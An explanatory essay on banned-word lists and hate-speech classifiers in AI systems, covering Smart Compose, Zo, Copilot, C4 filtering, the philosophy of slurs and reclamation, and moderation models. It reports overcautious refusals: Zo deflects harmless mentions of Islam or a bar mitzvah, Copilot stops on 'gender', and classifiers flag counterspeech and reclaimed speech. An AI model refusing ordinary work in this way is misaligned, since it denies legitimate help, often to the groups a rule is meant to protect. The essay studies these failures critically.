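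Spaces also complicate banned-word lists, because models encode a word differently when a space precedes it. In *Controllable Generation via Locally Constrained Resampling* (2024), a list of bad words and their space-prefixed variants became 871 tokens, some of which were objectionable only in combination with others.

Paech and colleagues built software to suppress clichés such as "voice barely above a whisper". It waits until the model has produced a complete banned phrase, returns to where the phrase began, lowers the probability of its first token, and lets the model choose again. They tested this backtracking on Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google. With 8,000 banned patterns, ordinary token banning reduced the writing quality to 28 out of 100, as scored by another model, and made the text repetitive, misspelled and incoherent. Backtracking removed every banned pattern and slightly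 improved the quality.

Frequent backtracking cut the rate of output by 69% to 96%, so a text took roughly 3 to 25 times as long. A list of slurs would probably slow output much less, because models produce slurs far less often than clichés and would rarely have to backtrack.

The ban can also be partial. At a strength s between 0 and 1, the software multiplies the probability of the word's first token by 10^(−10s), so a strength of 0.3 divides it by a thousand. A word that the context makes almost certain can still appear, so a partial ban on "tapestry" still allows an essay about tapestries. For slurs, this would help a historian who asks for a well-known quotation, but it would also help a bully whose request leaves only one likely word, because a word's predictability doesn't indicate whether its use is acceptable.

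Suppressing a word doesn't stop a model from producing an insult, because the model continues with the next most likely wording. Paech and colleagues cite earlier research in which models slightly misspelled the banned words or used closely related forms. They also note that telling a model to avoid certain words has limited effect and may backfire.

### Smart Compose, Zo and Copilot

In 2018, Google banned all gendered pronouns, which are inoffensive words, from the suggestions made by Smart Compose, a Gmail feature that suggests how to finish a sentence as the user types. That January, a company researcher had typed "I am meeting an investor next week", and the software suggested "Do you want to meet him?" According to Global News' *Google blocks gendered pronouns like 'her' or 'him'*, a Reuters story from November 2018, a team of about 15 engineers and designers tried several workarounds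 before imposing the ban, but found none bias-free or worthwhile. Google told Mashable that the ban was already in force when Smart Compose launched in May.

The ban on gendered pronouns affected fewer than 1% of the cases where Smart Compose would have made a suggestion. Users lost little because a suggestion tool can offer nothing and let them type "her" themselves. A chatbot that has to write an investor's biography does not have that option. Removing the pronouns also hid only one sign of the association between investors and men. At the time, predictive keyboards from Google and Apple still completed "police" as "policeman" and "sales" as "salesman".

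Google had previously used the same kind of remedy for pictures. In 2015, its photo service labelled a Black couple as gorillas. Google responded by blocking the labels "gorilla", "monkey" and "chimp", according to Quartz, which criticised the company for not diversifying the training pictures instead.

Microsoft's chatbot Zo, which had the persona of a teenage girl, avoided whole subjects, and this led it to dismiss harmless messages that mentioned Islam or Judaism. Microsoft released Zo in 2016, a few months after withdrawing Tay, a chatbot that Twitter users had led into posting racist and antisemitic abuse within a day. A Quartz writer talked to Zo periodically for more than a year. When she wrote "I get bullied sometimes", Zo replied sympathetically and asked what had happened. When she added "for being Muslim", Zo replied that it had no interest in discussing religion, or told her to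 stop talking about politics. A mention of a bar mitzvah also got a dismissive reply, while "We have church on Sunday" led to ordinary conversation.

A Microsoft spokesperson said Zo used a mixture of machine learning, rules and human intervention, so a word list may have been only part of the mechanism. But Zo behaved as though it relied on one, because a flagged term produced the same kind of deflection regardless of context. Muslims and Jews are the people most likely to mention Islam or a bar mitzvah in a friendly chat, so a filter meant to prevent a repeat of Tay's abuse deflected their messages.

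Zo was still unreliable on the subjects it was meant to avoid. Microsoft had programmed it to avoid religion and politics, but it told a BuzzFeed News reporter that the Quran was "very violent". Schlesinger and colleagues asked it to look up A Tribe Called Red, a Canadian group that blends hip-hop with First Nations music. When they asked what it thought, it answered "Choctaw", a people from a different part of North America. The researchers found the reply disrespectful, even though it contained no slur, because it treated distinct Indigenous nations as interchangeable. They argued that developers should train chatbots on varied conversations about race and have them pass unfamiliar subjects to more specialised chatbots.

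Shortly after Quartz contacted Microsoft, Zo became somewhat less abrupt. It tried to change the subject when the writer mentioned "Jews" or "Arabs", but still eventually left the conversation. Its reactions to the other terms she tested stayed the same.

In 2021, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt of New York University discovered a hidden list of 1,170 banned words in GitHub's Copilot, an assistant that completes programmers' code. NYU's *Banned* explains that Copilot stored the words as hashes, codes that a program computes from a text. A hash cannot easily be turned back into the original word, but anyone can compute the hashes of likely words and look for matches. OpenAI's *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) had reported that users could get Codex, the model behind the first Copilot, to write racist comments in code, and it suggested filtering outputs as one possible remedy.

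Besides offensive terms, the list contained "Israel", "Palestine", "communist", "liberal" and "socialist". Dolan-Gavitt called it "not a very sophisticated approach" and thought some entries were there to prevent embarrassment more than to protect users. Google's lists had similarly mixed purposes. The company kept slurs, mentions of its business rivals and mentions of tragic events out of its predictive text.

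Programmers later complained in a GitHub discussion, *Copilot stops working on gender*, that completions stopped in files containing "gender" or "sex". One worked in fashion, where databases routinely record both age and gender. Another had reported the behaviour as a bug because it was undocumented. Copilot stopped without explanation, so users had to work out for themselves that a single word was disabling it. These few complaints don't establish how many people were affected or which list was responsible.

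### The word list behind C4

A mistaken match in training data removes a text from the training of every model that uses the filtered collection, whereas one in Copilot interrupts a single piece of work. C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, is a collection of English web pages from an April 2019 crawl, used to train models such as Google's T5. To remove offensive language, its developers discarded every page containing any word from a public list. That list was originally meant to keep bad words out of a search engine's suggestions, where a false match would hide only one suggestion from a user.

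*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compared C4 with a version that had gone through every filter except the word list. The list removed about 8% of the pages, reducing them from 395 million to 365 million, but 21% of the text, reducing it from 198 billion to 156 billion tokens. The removed pages were therefore about three times as long as the others on average, at roughly 1,400 tokens against 430. This is probably because a single listed word was enough to remove a page, and a long page has more chances to contain one.

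The researchers then sorted a random sample of 100,000 removed pages into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others concerned science, medicine, law and politics.

The researchers also searched for words that refer to gender, sexual orientation, race and religion. Pages mentioning a sexual orientation were the most likely to be removed. In a small sample they read, 22% of the removed pages mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual, and several discussed subjects such as same-sex marriage. Most of the sampled pages did contain the kind of material the list was meant to remove, but removing the rest disproportionately affected gay and lesbian people.

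Dodge and colleagues used a statistical model to assign each page to its most probable dialect. The model was trained on 60 million tweets, whose locations linked their language to US census data on race and ethnicity. The word list removed 42% of pages in African American English and 32% in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% in White-aligned English.

Some of this gap may come from the method. The list includes a reclaimed slur common in African American English, and the same word could lead the model to assign a page to that dialect. The filter still removed these pages, but the 42% figure may not apply to everything Black Americans write online, because the model would classify much of it differently.

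African American English was also extremely rare in C4 for other reasons. It accounted for 0.07% of the pages that remained after filtering. If the list removed 42% of the pages in African American English, their share without the list would have been only about 0.11%. Dropping the list would have helped, but it would not have made C4 representative.

Dodge and colleagues recommended against using blocklists to filter web text for training sets. They expected models trained on the filtered text to perform poorly on writing by and about minorities, but they did not test this by training models with and without the list. Their recommendation is still persuasive, because a developer can block words in a finished product but cannot easily teach the model later what it missed in training.

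### Custom lists and image tools

Microsoft considers its standard filters sufficient for most purposes, but it now also offers blocklists. According to *How to use block lists in Microsoft Foundry models*, a deployer can create lists of up to 10,000 entries, each an exact term or a regular expression of up to 1,000 characters. The deployer chooses whether a list applies to prompts or to the model's answers, and a new entry takes effect in about five minutes. If a listed term appears in an answer, the answer ends there, and the deployer's software receives the name of the list containing the term. A children's site could use this to tell a pupil that a word was blocked and offer a way to report a mistake.

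Chinese authorities require providers to maintain a keyword library. Elsewhere, developers of image generators use lists for their own reasons. In 2023, OpenAI had a blocklist of public figures' names for DALL·E 3. *Value-Aligned Prompt Moderation via Zero-Shot Agentic Rewriting for Safe Image Generation* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) names static keyword filters among the main existing safety measures and gives the image generator Midjourney as an example. The paper's source on Midjourney dates from 2023, so it is weak evidence of what the company does now. OpenAI's more recent image system uses a language model to compare each request with the company's policy, which suggests that at least one large developer no longer relies on word lists alone.

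The system Zhao and colleagues designed starts with a list of banned words, but it also flags prompts that resemble a known unsafe phrase in meaning or combine ideas the researchers consider inappropriate together, such as pole dancing and a parliament. A language model then rewrites each flagged prompt, following instructions that include their own banned words, among them "blood", "drug" and "zombie". The researchers tested these parts together, so their results do not show how much the list contributes.

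Their examples suggest that word matching may be less crude for pictures than for text. "Zombie" is harmless in text, but an image model may associate it with gore. A prompt such as "naked running is forbidden" can still produce a nude runner, because image models represent prohibitions poorly. Ignoring the word "forbidden" would be a mistake when filtering an essay, where it changes the meaning of the sentence, but may be correct when filtering an image prompt.

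### The case for lists, and against secret ones

A banned-word list gives the same result every time for the same text, which neither a language model nor a person reliably does. Comparing strings also takes very little computing power. Anyone with access to the list can find the entry that caused a block and delete it within minutes, whereas changing what a model has learned may require more training. For these reasons, Veale argues that every program that generates new text should use a list, especially if it learns from its users. He notes that even a naive filter would have caught the slurs that Tay picked up.

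He also found that a list covers little when he built a Twitter bot that recommended books using comparisons collected from the internet. The bot's list blocked a joke that compared compassion to rape, but not one about becoming "as emotional as a woman", because each of those words is harmless alone.

A list's length also limits how easily people can inspect it. *How to Do Things with Deep Learning Code* (2023) describes the word lists of two text generators. One held 114 profane words, few enough that any reader can spot that "goddamned" is missing. The other had 5,763,399 words and phrases, far too many for anyone to review by hand.

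Companies usually keep their lists secret because, according to Veale, people who know the entries can avoid them. But people can also evade secret lists, and secrecy often fails. In 2016, Coca-Cola invited the public to add captions to animated pictures and filtered the text with an unpublished list. The writer Ian Bogost ran an English dictionary through the app and found that it rejected "capitalism", "igloo" and "taco". Dolan-Gavitt's discovery shows that hashing didn't keep Copilot's list secret either.

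Keeping a list secret prevents legitimate users from finding out what went wrong and outsiders from checking whom the list affects. Dodge and colleagues could measure the removals from C4 because the list and the unfiltered pages were available, and Schlesinger and colleagues could object to the loss of "Pakistan" because Kazemi had published his code and his reasons. Nobody could criticize Copilot's list in this way until an outsider recovered it.

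Companies have some reason to withhold the disguised spellings of slurs, since publishing them would show people which ones to avoid. That reason does not apply to words like "gender" or "Palestine", because a harasser gains almost nothing from learning that they are on the list. A programmer whose software has stopped working because of such a word needs to know that it is banned.

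## The same word used, quoted or reclaimed

A blocklist can find a slur, but it cannot determine what the writer is doing with the word. Philosophers distinguish between using a word and mentioning it. "Bananas have a peel" uses the word "bananas" to talk about fruit, while "'Bananas' has seven letters" mentions it, because the sentence is about the word itself. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) gives these examples and also treats reported speech as mention. A dictionary, a court transcript and a moderator's report can all mention a slur without calling anyone by it.

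Members of a targeted group reclaim a slur when they use it to express pride or closeness. They are still using the word to refer to people, so a rule that exempts only mentions would block reclaimed uses. Fiction is hard to classify as either use or mention. The sheriff in the screenplay uses a slur against another character, but the screenwriter is not calling any real person by it.

### What makes a slur offensive

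According to content theories, a slur refers to a group and also conveys something derogatory about it. In some of these theories the derogatory message is part of the word's meaning, while in others it is something the speaker implies or takes for granted by choosing the slur over a neutral word.

The philosophers Luvell Anderson and Ernie Lepore rejected this view in 2013. They argued that slurs are prohibited words and that speakers offend by breaking the prohibition. Their argument relies heavily on cases where a slur is quoted. Someone who says that a particular word is an insulting term for Jewish people reports a fact and insults nobody, yet hearing the word may still offend. If the offence came from the word's content, quoting it should remove the offence, because the speaker is not applying that content to anyone.

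Jeshion (2025), in *Slurs, Inflammatory Language, and the Specificity Problem*, agrees that breaking a taboo causes offence but argues that this cannot explain how slurs derogate people. If a racist uses a slur among other racists who don't object to it, nobody present takes offence, but the speaker has still demeaned the group the slur targets.

Lepore later changed his account, and in *Slurring Words, Slurring Articulations* (2022) he attributed the offence to negative associations that certain sounds and spellings trigger. He developed this view with Una Stojnić in *Inflammatory Language*, the book that Jeshion criticises. Their evidence includes words that merely resemble slurs. In 1999, an aide to the mayor of Washington, DC, described a budget with an old word for "stingy" that sounds like the n-word but is unrelated to it, and a Black colleague complained. In 2020, students at the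 University of Southern California said a lecturer had caused them pain by pronouncing a common Mandarin filler word, similar to "um", that sounds like the n-word.

Jeshion replies that a theory of slurs can combine several mechanisms. A slur's meaning may explain how a speaker derogates someone, while stereotypes, past oppression and the broken taboo explain other harms. A Mandarin filler word may upset people through a different mechanism from the one that makes a slur an insult.

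Antony (2025), in *A Defense of Lexical Accounts of Slurs*, traces a slur's offence to the word's history. Typically, outsiders gave the group the name in a context of oppression, and people who approve of that oppression still use it. Antony notes that "Draco called you a you-know-what" could hurt Hermione, a character in the Harry Potter books, even though nobody has said the slur. She also recalls white eight-year-olds at a summer camp who shouted the n-word at her when they were angry, apparently thinking it was a general insult. Their ignorance of what made the word a slur would not have protected a Black child who heard it.

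Jeshion's combined approach is the most useful for a developer because it separates whether a text derogates anyone from whether the word will hurt the people who read it. A word list merges these two questions, but a quoted slur can hurt readers even when the text derogates no one.

### Quotation, dictionaries and fiction

If derogatory content is the only problem, a system should normally allow quotations and dictionary entries, because neither applies that content to anyone. It should also allow a villain's dialogue, unless the work as a whole endorses the villain. OpenAI's exception for critical and educational contexts follows similar reasoning, although it doesn't clearly cover novels.

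If the problem with a slur is that the word is prohibited, a dictionary that prints it breaks the prohibition just as a bully does, unless the prohibition exempts dictionaries. *Unmasking Slurs*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, describes a widespread view that simply pronouncing the n-word activates it, even inside quotation marks. A blocklist enforces this kind of prohibition. Taboos often have exceptions that people understand without writing them down, but someone has to specify those exceptions for software.

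The account based on sounds and spellings gives developers a reason to mask letters with asterisks. A historian could still identify the word in a quotation, but would not see the spelling that triggers the associations. Antony's example about Hermione suggests that masking has limits, because a reader who works out the word may still be hurt by it.

Antony's discussion of *Huckleberry Finn* shows why fiction is a difficult case under her account. The narrator is a boy in Missouri before the Civil War, and Mark Twain wrote that he had reproduced the local dialects painstakingly. If the dialects are accurate, Huck would have learned the n-word as the ordinary name for Black people. He may mean no insult, but readers know the word's history and can still find it painful. A model that replaced the word in a similar story would spare those readers but hide how casually people like Huck's neighbours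 degraded others.

Antony also imagines a prosecutor who, after apologising to the court, quotes an attacker's slur because the exact words may show that the attack was a hate crime. She expects the quotation to cause difficult feelings, but of a different kind from those a hateful use would cause. A transcription tool that replaced the word with a dash would remove part of the evidence.

### Pride and insular reclamation

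*Pride and Prejudiced* (Jeshion, 2020) distinguishes two main kinds of reclamation, and *Slur Reclamation* (Jusińska, 2021) explains them in detail. In pride reclamation, members of a group use the word to express pride in belonging to the group, and publicly present the word as a suitable name for it. "Queer" is the standard example. In insular reclamation, they use the word among themselves to express camaraderie in the face of oppression, without offering it to outsiders. Jeshion's main example is the n-word.

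Reclamation begins when a few speakers start using a slur in a new way. Others imitate them, and the new use eventually becomes a convention, though the old meaning may survive. For example, activists handed out a flyer titled "Queers Read This" at New York's 1990 Pride parade, and many people now use "queer" as a neutral umbrella term, but others continued to use it as an insult throughout its reclamation.

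Whether outsiders may use a reclaimed word depends on how the group reclaimed it. The group that reclaimed "queer" adopted it as a public name, which tacitly authorised others to use it. Outsiders have no such permission when members use a word among themselves to express camaraderie based on shared discrimination.

Jusińska contrasts this account with one by the philosopher Claudia Bianchi, who argues that people who reclaim a slur echo the bigot's word to reject the bigot's attitude, often ironically. When one gay man uses a slur to tell a gay friend about a colleague, the friend can easily recognise the irony. A straight speaker may intend the same irony, but anyone who overhears him could take the remark as sincere. Bianchi allows exceptions for selected outsiders in carefully controlled situations.

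A language model belongs to none of these groups. On either account, it can call a university course "queer studies", but it has no standing to address a Black user with the n-word, even if the user says it first. Writing dialogue between two Black characters is different, because the characters are the speakers. A rule on reclaimed slurs therefore has to distinguish what the model says in its own voice from what it writes for other speakers.

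### The argument for blocking every occurrence

A developer could argue for blocking every occurrence of a slur on the grounds that the system cannot identify who is speaking, that the word can hurt people whatever the speaker's purpose, and that wrongly allowing it does more harm than wrongly refusing it. On this view, the system should refuse every use because it cannot reliably identify the acceptable ones.

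A chatbot usually cannot check a user's identity, such as whether they are Black or gay. This matters less when a word is quoted or discussed rather than used, because a system can often recognise that from the text alone.

Gligorić and colleagues tested this with counterspeech, replies that challenge hateful or false statements and often repeat them in doing so. In one example, the writer traces the charge that "Jews are born greedy" to medieval stereotypes. The researchers paired hateful statements with replies by human experts. They asked several models whether each text used or mentioned the problematic language and, separately, whether it was hate speech.

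GPT-4, the best model overall, mistook 20% of the replies for uses. It classified 8.9% of the replies as hate speech and missed 20% of the genuinely hateful statements. The toxicity score from Perspective API, a widely used service that scores comments for abuse, did worse, wrongly flagging 20% of the replies and missing 37% of the hateful statements.

Across hate speech and misinformation, GPT-4 wrongly flagged 15.8% of the replies it had mistaken for uses, but 4.5% of those it had recognised as mentions. Its error rate also varied with the group discussed. It wrongly flagged 12.2% of replies to hatred of Jews and 1.2% of replies to hatred of women.

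GPT-4 flagged replies to hate speech more often when they contained quotation marks. It flagged two of the seven replies with quotation marks (28.6%) and six of the 83 without them (7.2%). These small numbers are weak evidence, although the replies to misinformation showed the same pattern. The researchers suggest that people tend to quote word for word when the original language is severe.

Gligorić and colleagues then expanded GPT-4's prompt with a definition of use and mention, a statement that mentioning hateful language does not make a text hateful, examples, and an instruction to reason step by step. The share of replies wrongly flagged as hate speech fell from 8.9% to 1.6%, while the share of real hate speech detected fell only from 80% to 77.6%. This improvement required no information about who wrote the texts.

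Unlike many mentions, the replies openly disagreed with what they repeated. In the tests on misinformation, the models made fewer errors when a reply used strong words such as "lying". The method may work less well for a dictionary entry or a historian's table of slogans, which contain no such disagreement. Gligorić and colleagues also acknowledge that people could disguise abuse as counterspeech.

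### Do members of the community agree?

Reclaimed slurs are a harder case because the text often doesn't show whether the speaker belongs to the group. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, asked members of the targeted groups to judge 300 social media posts, 100 each for the n-word, the f-word (here the slur for gay men) and the b-word for women. For each post, annotators recorded whether the use was derogatory, whom the slur targeted and, if the author belonged to the group, what kind of reclamation was present. They also recorded whether a moderation system should report the post as hate speech if the author belonged to the group, and whether it should if the author did not.

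The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Scores of 0.80 or more count as high. Average agreement across the questions was 0.21 for the b-word, 0.15 for the f-word and 0.06 for the n-word.

The table also compares annotators' judgements with Perspective API's score for identity attacks. The gap is the average difference between that score and the share of annotators who would report the post. The reporting percentages are shares of all the annotators' judgements.

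| Slur | Agreement (alpha) | Would report if author is a member | Would report if author is an outsider | Perspective gap, member | Perspective gap, outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| n-word | 0.06 | 24% | 54% | 0.42 | 0.14 |
| f-word | 0.15 | 29% | 56% | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| b-word | 0.21 | 41% | 56% | 0.18 | 0.22 |

Annotators were more than twice as likely to want an n-word post reported if an outsider had written it. Perspective's scores for n-word posts were far closer to the judgements about outsiders, and none was below 0.40. A Black user who writes the word to friends would therefore tend to receive a score suited to an insult from an outsider.

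But even when the researchers told annotators to assume that the author was a member of the group, agreement on whether to report the post was only 0.17 to 0.20, depending on the slur. These results suggest that knowing who is speaking would help a system on average but still leave many posts in dispute.

Some of the disagreement came from missing context. Annotators saw posts in which the b-word referred to an actual dog and the f-word to a cigarette, its ordinary British meaning. One n-word post paraphrased a song by the rapper Noname, which Perspective's score did not take into account. Interviews with seven annotators also showed differences within the groups. One trans interviewee did not reclaim the f-word because they saw it as reclaimed mainly by gay men who are not trans. Another heard more malice in the n-word ending in "-er" than in the one ending in "-a".

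Only 21 people completed the annotations. The researchers recruited them through Black in AI, Queer in AI and Women in ML, which are networks for people in artificial intelligence and machine learning, so the annotators probably knew far more about moderation software than most members of their communities. The paper also gives inconsistent numbers of annotators for each slur. One passage lists nine for the b-word and six for each of the others, while another lists nine for the f-word. The label totals match the first passage.

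The researchers also selected posts that another automated system had rated as either highly toxic or not toxic, so the collection does not show how often people reclaim slurs online. Still, agreement this low among people with similar professional backgrounds gives little reason to expect consensus in the wider community.

### Eight systems and three slurs

In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) used the same 300 posts to test whether newer systems could recognise reclamation. They tested four moderation systems (OpenAI's Omni-Moderation, Meta's LlamaGuard 3, Google's ShieldGemma and AllenAI's WildGuard) and four general-purpose models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and WildLlama), and compared each system's verdicts with the annotators' majority label.

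None of the systems agreed reliably with the annotators. Their overall scores on Cohen's kappa ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, where 0, as with alpha, means agreement no better than chance. Agreement was highest for the b-word. For the n-word, nearly every system scored below zero, and the best, Llama 3.1, reached only 0.04. Systems built for moderation did not consistently score higher than the general models.

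About 59% of the posts had the majority label "reclaimed", so a program that always gave that answer would be right about 59% of the time. Only GPT-4o and Omni-Moderation did better, and only with definitions added to their prompts. WildGuard flagged every reclaimed post as harmful. LlamaGuard 3 also flagged reclaimed uses of the n-word and f-word at high rates, although camaraderie between friends does not fit its policy's definition of hate as content that "demeans or dehumanizes people".

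Adding definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use had mixed effects. Chance and Chang measured them with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of reclaimed posts a system finds with how often its "reclaimed" labels are correct. F1 rose for GPT-4o, Omni-Moderation, Gemma 2 and ShieldGemma, but fell for Llama 3.1 and WildLlama. LlamaGuard 3 and WildGuard have fixed output formats, so the researchers could not steer them this way.

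ShieldGemma's F1 rose from 0.45 to 0.64 after researchers added a sentence to its policy stating that reclaimed language is not a violation. But the change lowered its estimated probability of a violation by 0.13 on average for posts with reclaimed language and by 0.06 for derogatory posts. For the n-word, the reductions were almost equal, at 0.15 and 0.13. ShieldGemma had mostly become more lenient, which raises F1 when most of the posts are reclaimed. Labeling every post "reclaimed" would have produced an F1 of about 0.74.

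The models that explained their decisions began to repeat the definitions. "Camaraderie" and "pride" became common in explanations of reclaimed uses, whatever the slur. Earlier explanations had mentioned affection and playfulness for the b-word and relationships for the f-word. Chance and Chang conclude that definitions change models' explanations more than their decisions.

However, the test doesn't isolate the effect of definitions. The longer prompt also included an instruction for the general models to assume that the author belonged to the community. The annotators' question about reclamation included this assumption but the original prompt did not, so some of the later improvement may come from removing that mismatch.

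The audit also inferred judgements about reclamation from systems that were not designed to detect it. Chance and Chang treated any "unsafe" verdict from LlamaGuard 3 as a judgement that the slur was derogatory, although the system can flag a post for other reasons. WildGuard was built to assess requests to chatbots, but they gave it free-standing posts. They say both that Omni-Moderation returns scores and that they prompted it for written explanations, so its results are particularly hard to interpret. The majority labels come from annotators who often disagreed, and newer models may perform differently from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1.

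Definitions probably helped more in the study by Gligorić and colleagues because a reply that rejects a hateful claim usually contains evidence that it is only mentioning the claim. A post reading "this is my" followed by a slur may contain no evidence of who wrote it or how the friend would take it, and a better definition can't supply that evidence.

Both studies of reclamation used posts written by people, so their results may not transfer to model-generated text. A request for generated text can include information that a post leaves out. A screenwriter who asks for an affectionate argument between two Black brothers has specified who is speaking and how they feel about each other. The model doesn't need to verify the screenwriter's race, because the speakers are fictional.

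### Can the same string wound?

A slur can hurt people even when the speaker means no harm. *Response to Pullum on slurs*, another Language Log post, argues that slurs viscerally remind people of the hurt that earlier uses caused them. *Don't you know that you're toxic?*, a conference talk on how people process reclaimed slurs, reports experiments in which reclamation substantially weakened a slur's force but did not erase it. Developers should not assume that quotation marks or a friendly tone make a slur harmless.

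But the possibility of hurt cannot justify a total ban by itself. The same reasoning would ban the Mandarin filler word.

How likely a slur is to hurt, and how badly, depends partly on who reads it. Someone who pastes in a message and asks what a slur in it means has already seen the word, but someone who asks for a summary of the civil rights movement may not expect to see one spelled out. A developer could therefore let a model explain or quote a slur on request but not introduce one unasked. This approach protects fewer people when users publish the output, because others may then see a word that only the user chose to read.

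### What each mistake costs

Wrongly allowing a request often does more harm than wrongly refusing one. If a model writes abuse for a bully, the target may suffer for a long time, while a novelist who gets a refusal can write the line herself. Refusing to help with counterspeech is more harmful than refusing the novelist, because it leaves hatred unanswered. These refusals also weigh heavily on the groups that the rule is meant to protect, since their members have the most reason to discuss, answer or reclaim the slurs.

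A total block can do more harm than good even if each wrong permission is worse than each wrong refusal, because wrong refusals may be far more common. As with any word list, the balance depends on what share of the matches are hateful. If 41% were derogatory, as in the collection of 300 posts, a total block would do more good than harm only if a wrong permission were more than 1.4 times as bad as a wrong refusal.

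That percentage does not describe the requests a real chatbot receives. A developer who wants to block every occurrence of a slur would need to estimate what share of the word's uses in that product are hateful, and that share could differ greatly between a dictionary and a messaging app. The case for a total block is strongest where almost no legitimate use exists, such as when a customer service bot addresses customers by a slur.

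## Hateful meaning without a listed word: classifiers and written policies

A banned-word list will not catch a sentence that calls a county's Black families criminals by nature. To catch such sentences, developers use trained classifiers or language models given a written policy.

### Learning a rule from examples

To build a classifier for hateful text, a developer has people label thousands of examples as violating a policy or complying with it. Training then adjusts the classifier until its scores, usually between 0 and 1, separate the two sets.

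OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) notes that a classifier of this kind never receives the policy. The classifier infers the rule from what the unsafe examples have in common, which may not be what the policy's writers intended. If most training texts that mention gay people are abusive, it can learn to treat the word "gay" as a sign of abuse. *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation* (Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues, 2024) gives "I'm gay" as a typical example of a statement wrongly flagged in this way.

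Trained classifiers run quickly and need little compute, but a developer who changes the rule, for example to permit hateful dialogue in fiction, has to collect new labels and retrain the classifier.

### ShieldGemma's yes-or-no question

A language model can take the policy as part of its input, as Google's moderation model ShieldGemma does (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2024). The input contains the text, a short rule against content that "expresses, incites, or promotes hate" based on race, religion, disability and similar traits, and the question of whether the text violates the rule. The model's answer must begin with "Yes" or "No". When ShieldGemma checks a chatbot's output, it also receives the user's request, so the sheriff's speech would come with the instruction to write a screenplay.

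The software uses the model's raw values for the tokens "Yes" and "No" instead of the written answer:

score = exp(yes) / (exp(yes) + exp(no))

Here exp(x) means the constant e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. This makes both values positive, so dividing the "Yes" value by their sum gives a score between 0 and 1. If the raw values are 1.2 for "Yes" and 0.8 for "No", the score is 3.32 / (3.32 + 2.23), or about 0.60. A deployer would block this text with a threshold of 0.5 but allow it with a threshold of 0.7. The score depends only on the difference between the raw values, which is 0.4 here and would have to be about 0.85 for a score of 0.7.

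The full formula divides the raw values by a temperature. Zeng and colleagues set it to 1, but a text that scores 0.60 at that setting would score 0.55 at 2. A score of 0.60 therefore does not mean that 60% of people would call the text hateful. A deployer has to check a sample that people have labelled to find out how often texts with a given score break the rule.

ShieldGemma also learned from examples. Zeng and colleagues trained it on 10,500 texts, most of them written by another language model, and three human raters decided the labels by majority vote. One prompt generated for the hate category asked for a report on how hot-headed and bossy head chefs are. Chefs are not a protected group, which shows why the team had people assign the labels. To discourage the model from treating a group's name as evidence of hate, the team also copied texts, swapped one identity term for another, and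 kept the original label.

ShieldGemma's developers concede that swapping the group named in a text can still change the classifier's verdict. They also warn that the classifier may be overly conservative, and they recommend that deployers adjust the threshold to their own use.

### Severity levels and default settings

A score for how likely a text is to break a rule leaves out how bad the violation would be. Microsoft's filters sort text by severity instead. In its hate category, Microsoft defines four levels:

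| Level | What it includes |
|---|---|
| Safe | Hate-related terms in education, history, medicine or statistics |
| Low | Slurs quoted in dictionaries, research or media; limited hate speech in fiction; stereotypes and prejudiced views; text that protects or praises a group |
| Medium | Insults and mockery of groups; claims that a group is inferior; denial of the Holocaust or slavery |
| High | Hateful propaganda; calls for violence; praise of genocide |

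The deployer chooses the level at which blocking starts. Microsoft blocks content rated medium or higher by default for text models on one of its hosting services, so a dictionary entry for a slur should pass. A single line from the sheriff might also pass, because it could count as limited hate speech in fiction. A long speech about the inferiority of Black people might not, because Microsoft mentions fiction only at the low level of this category.

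The strictest setting blocks everything rated low severity or above. Microsoft counts the protection of identity groups as low-severity content, so a children's site using this setting would, on a literal reading, also block a plea for tolerance. The same hosting service applies this setting to image models by default, and one of Microsoft's examples of a low-severity picture is a representation of the "No Hate Speech" movement. The classifiers may not follow the definitions this closely. If they do, the policy requires them to block that picture, and better training would not prevent it.

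Deployers can also misread the settings. One table in Microsoft's documentation calls the low threshold the "least restrictive setting", although it flags the most content. Another Microsoft page correctly describes it as the strictest.

Google gives each text two scores, one for the probability that it is harmful and one for severity. Either score can trigger a block under the default method, according to Google's *Safety and content filters*. In one sample from the documentation, a programmer tells the Gemini model to be as mean as possible and asks for five disrespectful things to say to the universe after stubbing a toe. At the strictest setting, the filter blocked the answer as harassment, with a probability of 0.72 and a severity of 0.31. Google defines harassment as abuse of another individual, but the prompt asked for insults aimed at the universe. In a second sample with the same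 prompt and settings, the harassment probability was below 0.001, presumably because the model had written a different answer.

Google leaves these adjustable filters off by default for Gemini 2.5 Flash and later models. Filters for child sexual abuse material and sensitive personal information stay on. A deployer who changes nothing therefore relies on the model's own training to prevent hateful text. Microsoft turns the filters on by default for the OpenAI models it hosts and lets only approved customers turn them off.

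### Policies that the deployer writes

In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models that anyone can download. Each takes a policy and a text and returns a verdict with its reasoning. The deployer writes the policy and can change it without retraining the model. With the same model, a screenwriting service could permit hateful dialogue for fictional characters, while a publisher of school readers could forbid it.

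In *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), OpenAI gave the models several policies at once and counted a text as correct only if the verdict was right under every policy. The larger model was correct on 46.3% of texts and the smaller one on 43.6%. OpenAI did not report the number of policies, but if there were five, with independent errors, an accuracy of about 86% on each would produce the larger model's result. On a public set of texts from 2022, both models had an F1 score of 0.83.

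OpenAI found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can still perform better than its reasoning models, which are also slow. OpenAI runs a similar internal tool, Safety Reasoner, and in some subject areas it uses small classifiers to select the texts that the tool examines. In some recent launches, this kind of reasoning used as much as 16% of the total computing power. OpenAI also warns that the written reasoning may contain invented material that does not reflect the policy, so a deployer cannot rely on it to explain why the model blocked something.

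A model can apply a policy's written exception to cases it wasn't meant to cover, as Chance and Chang found with ShieldGemma and reclaimed slurs.

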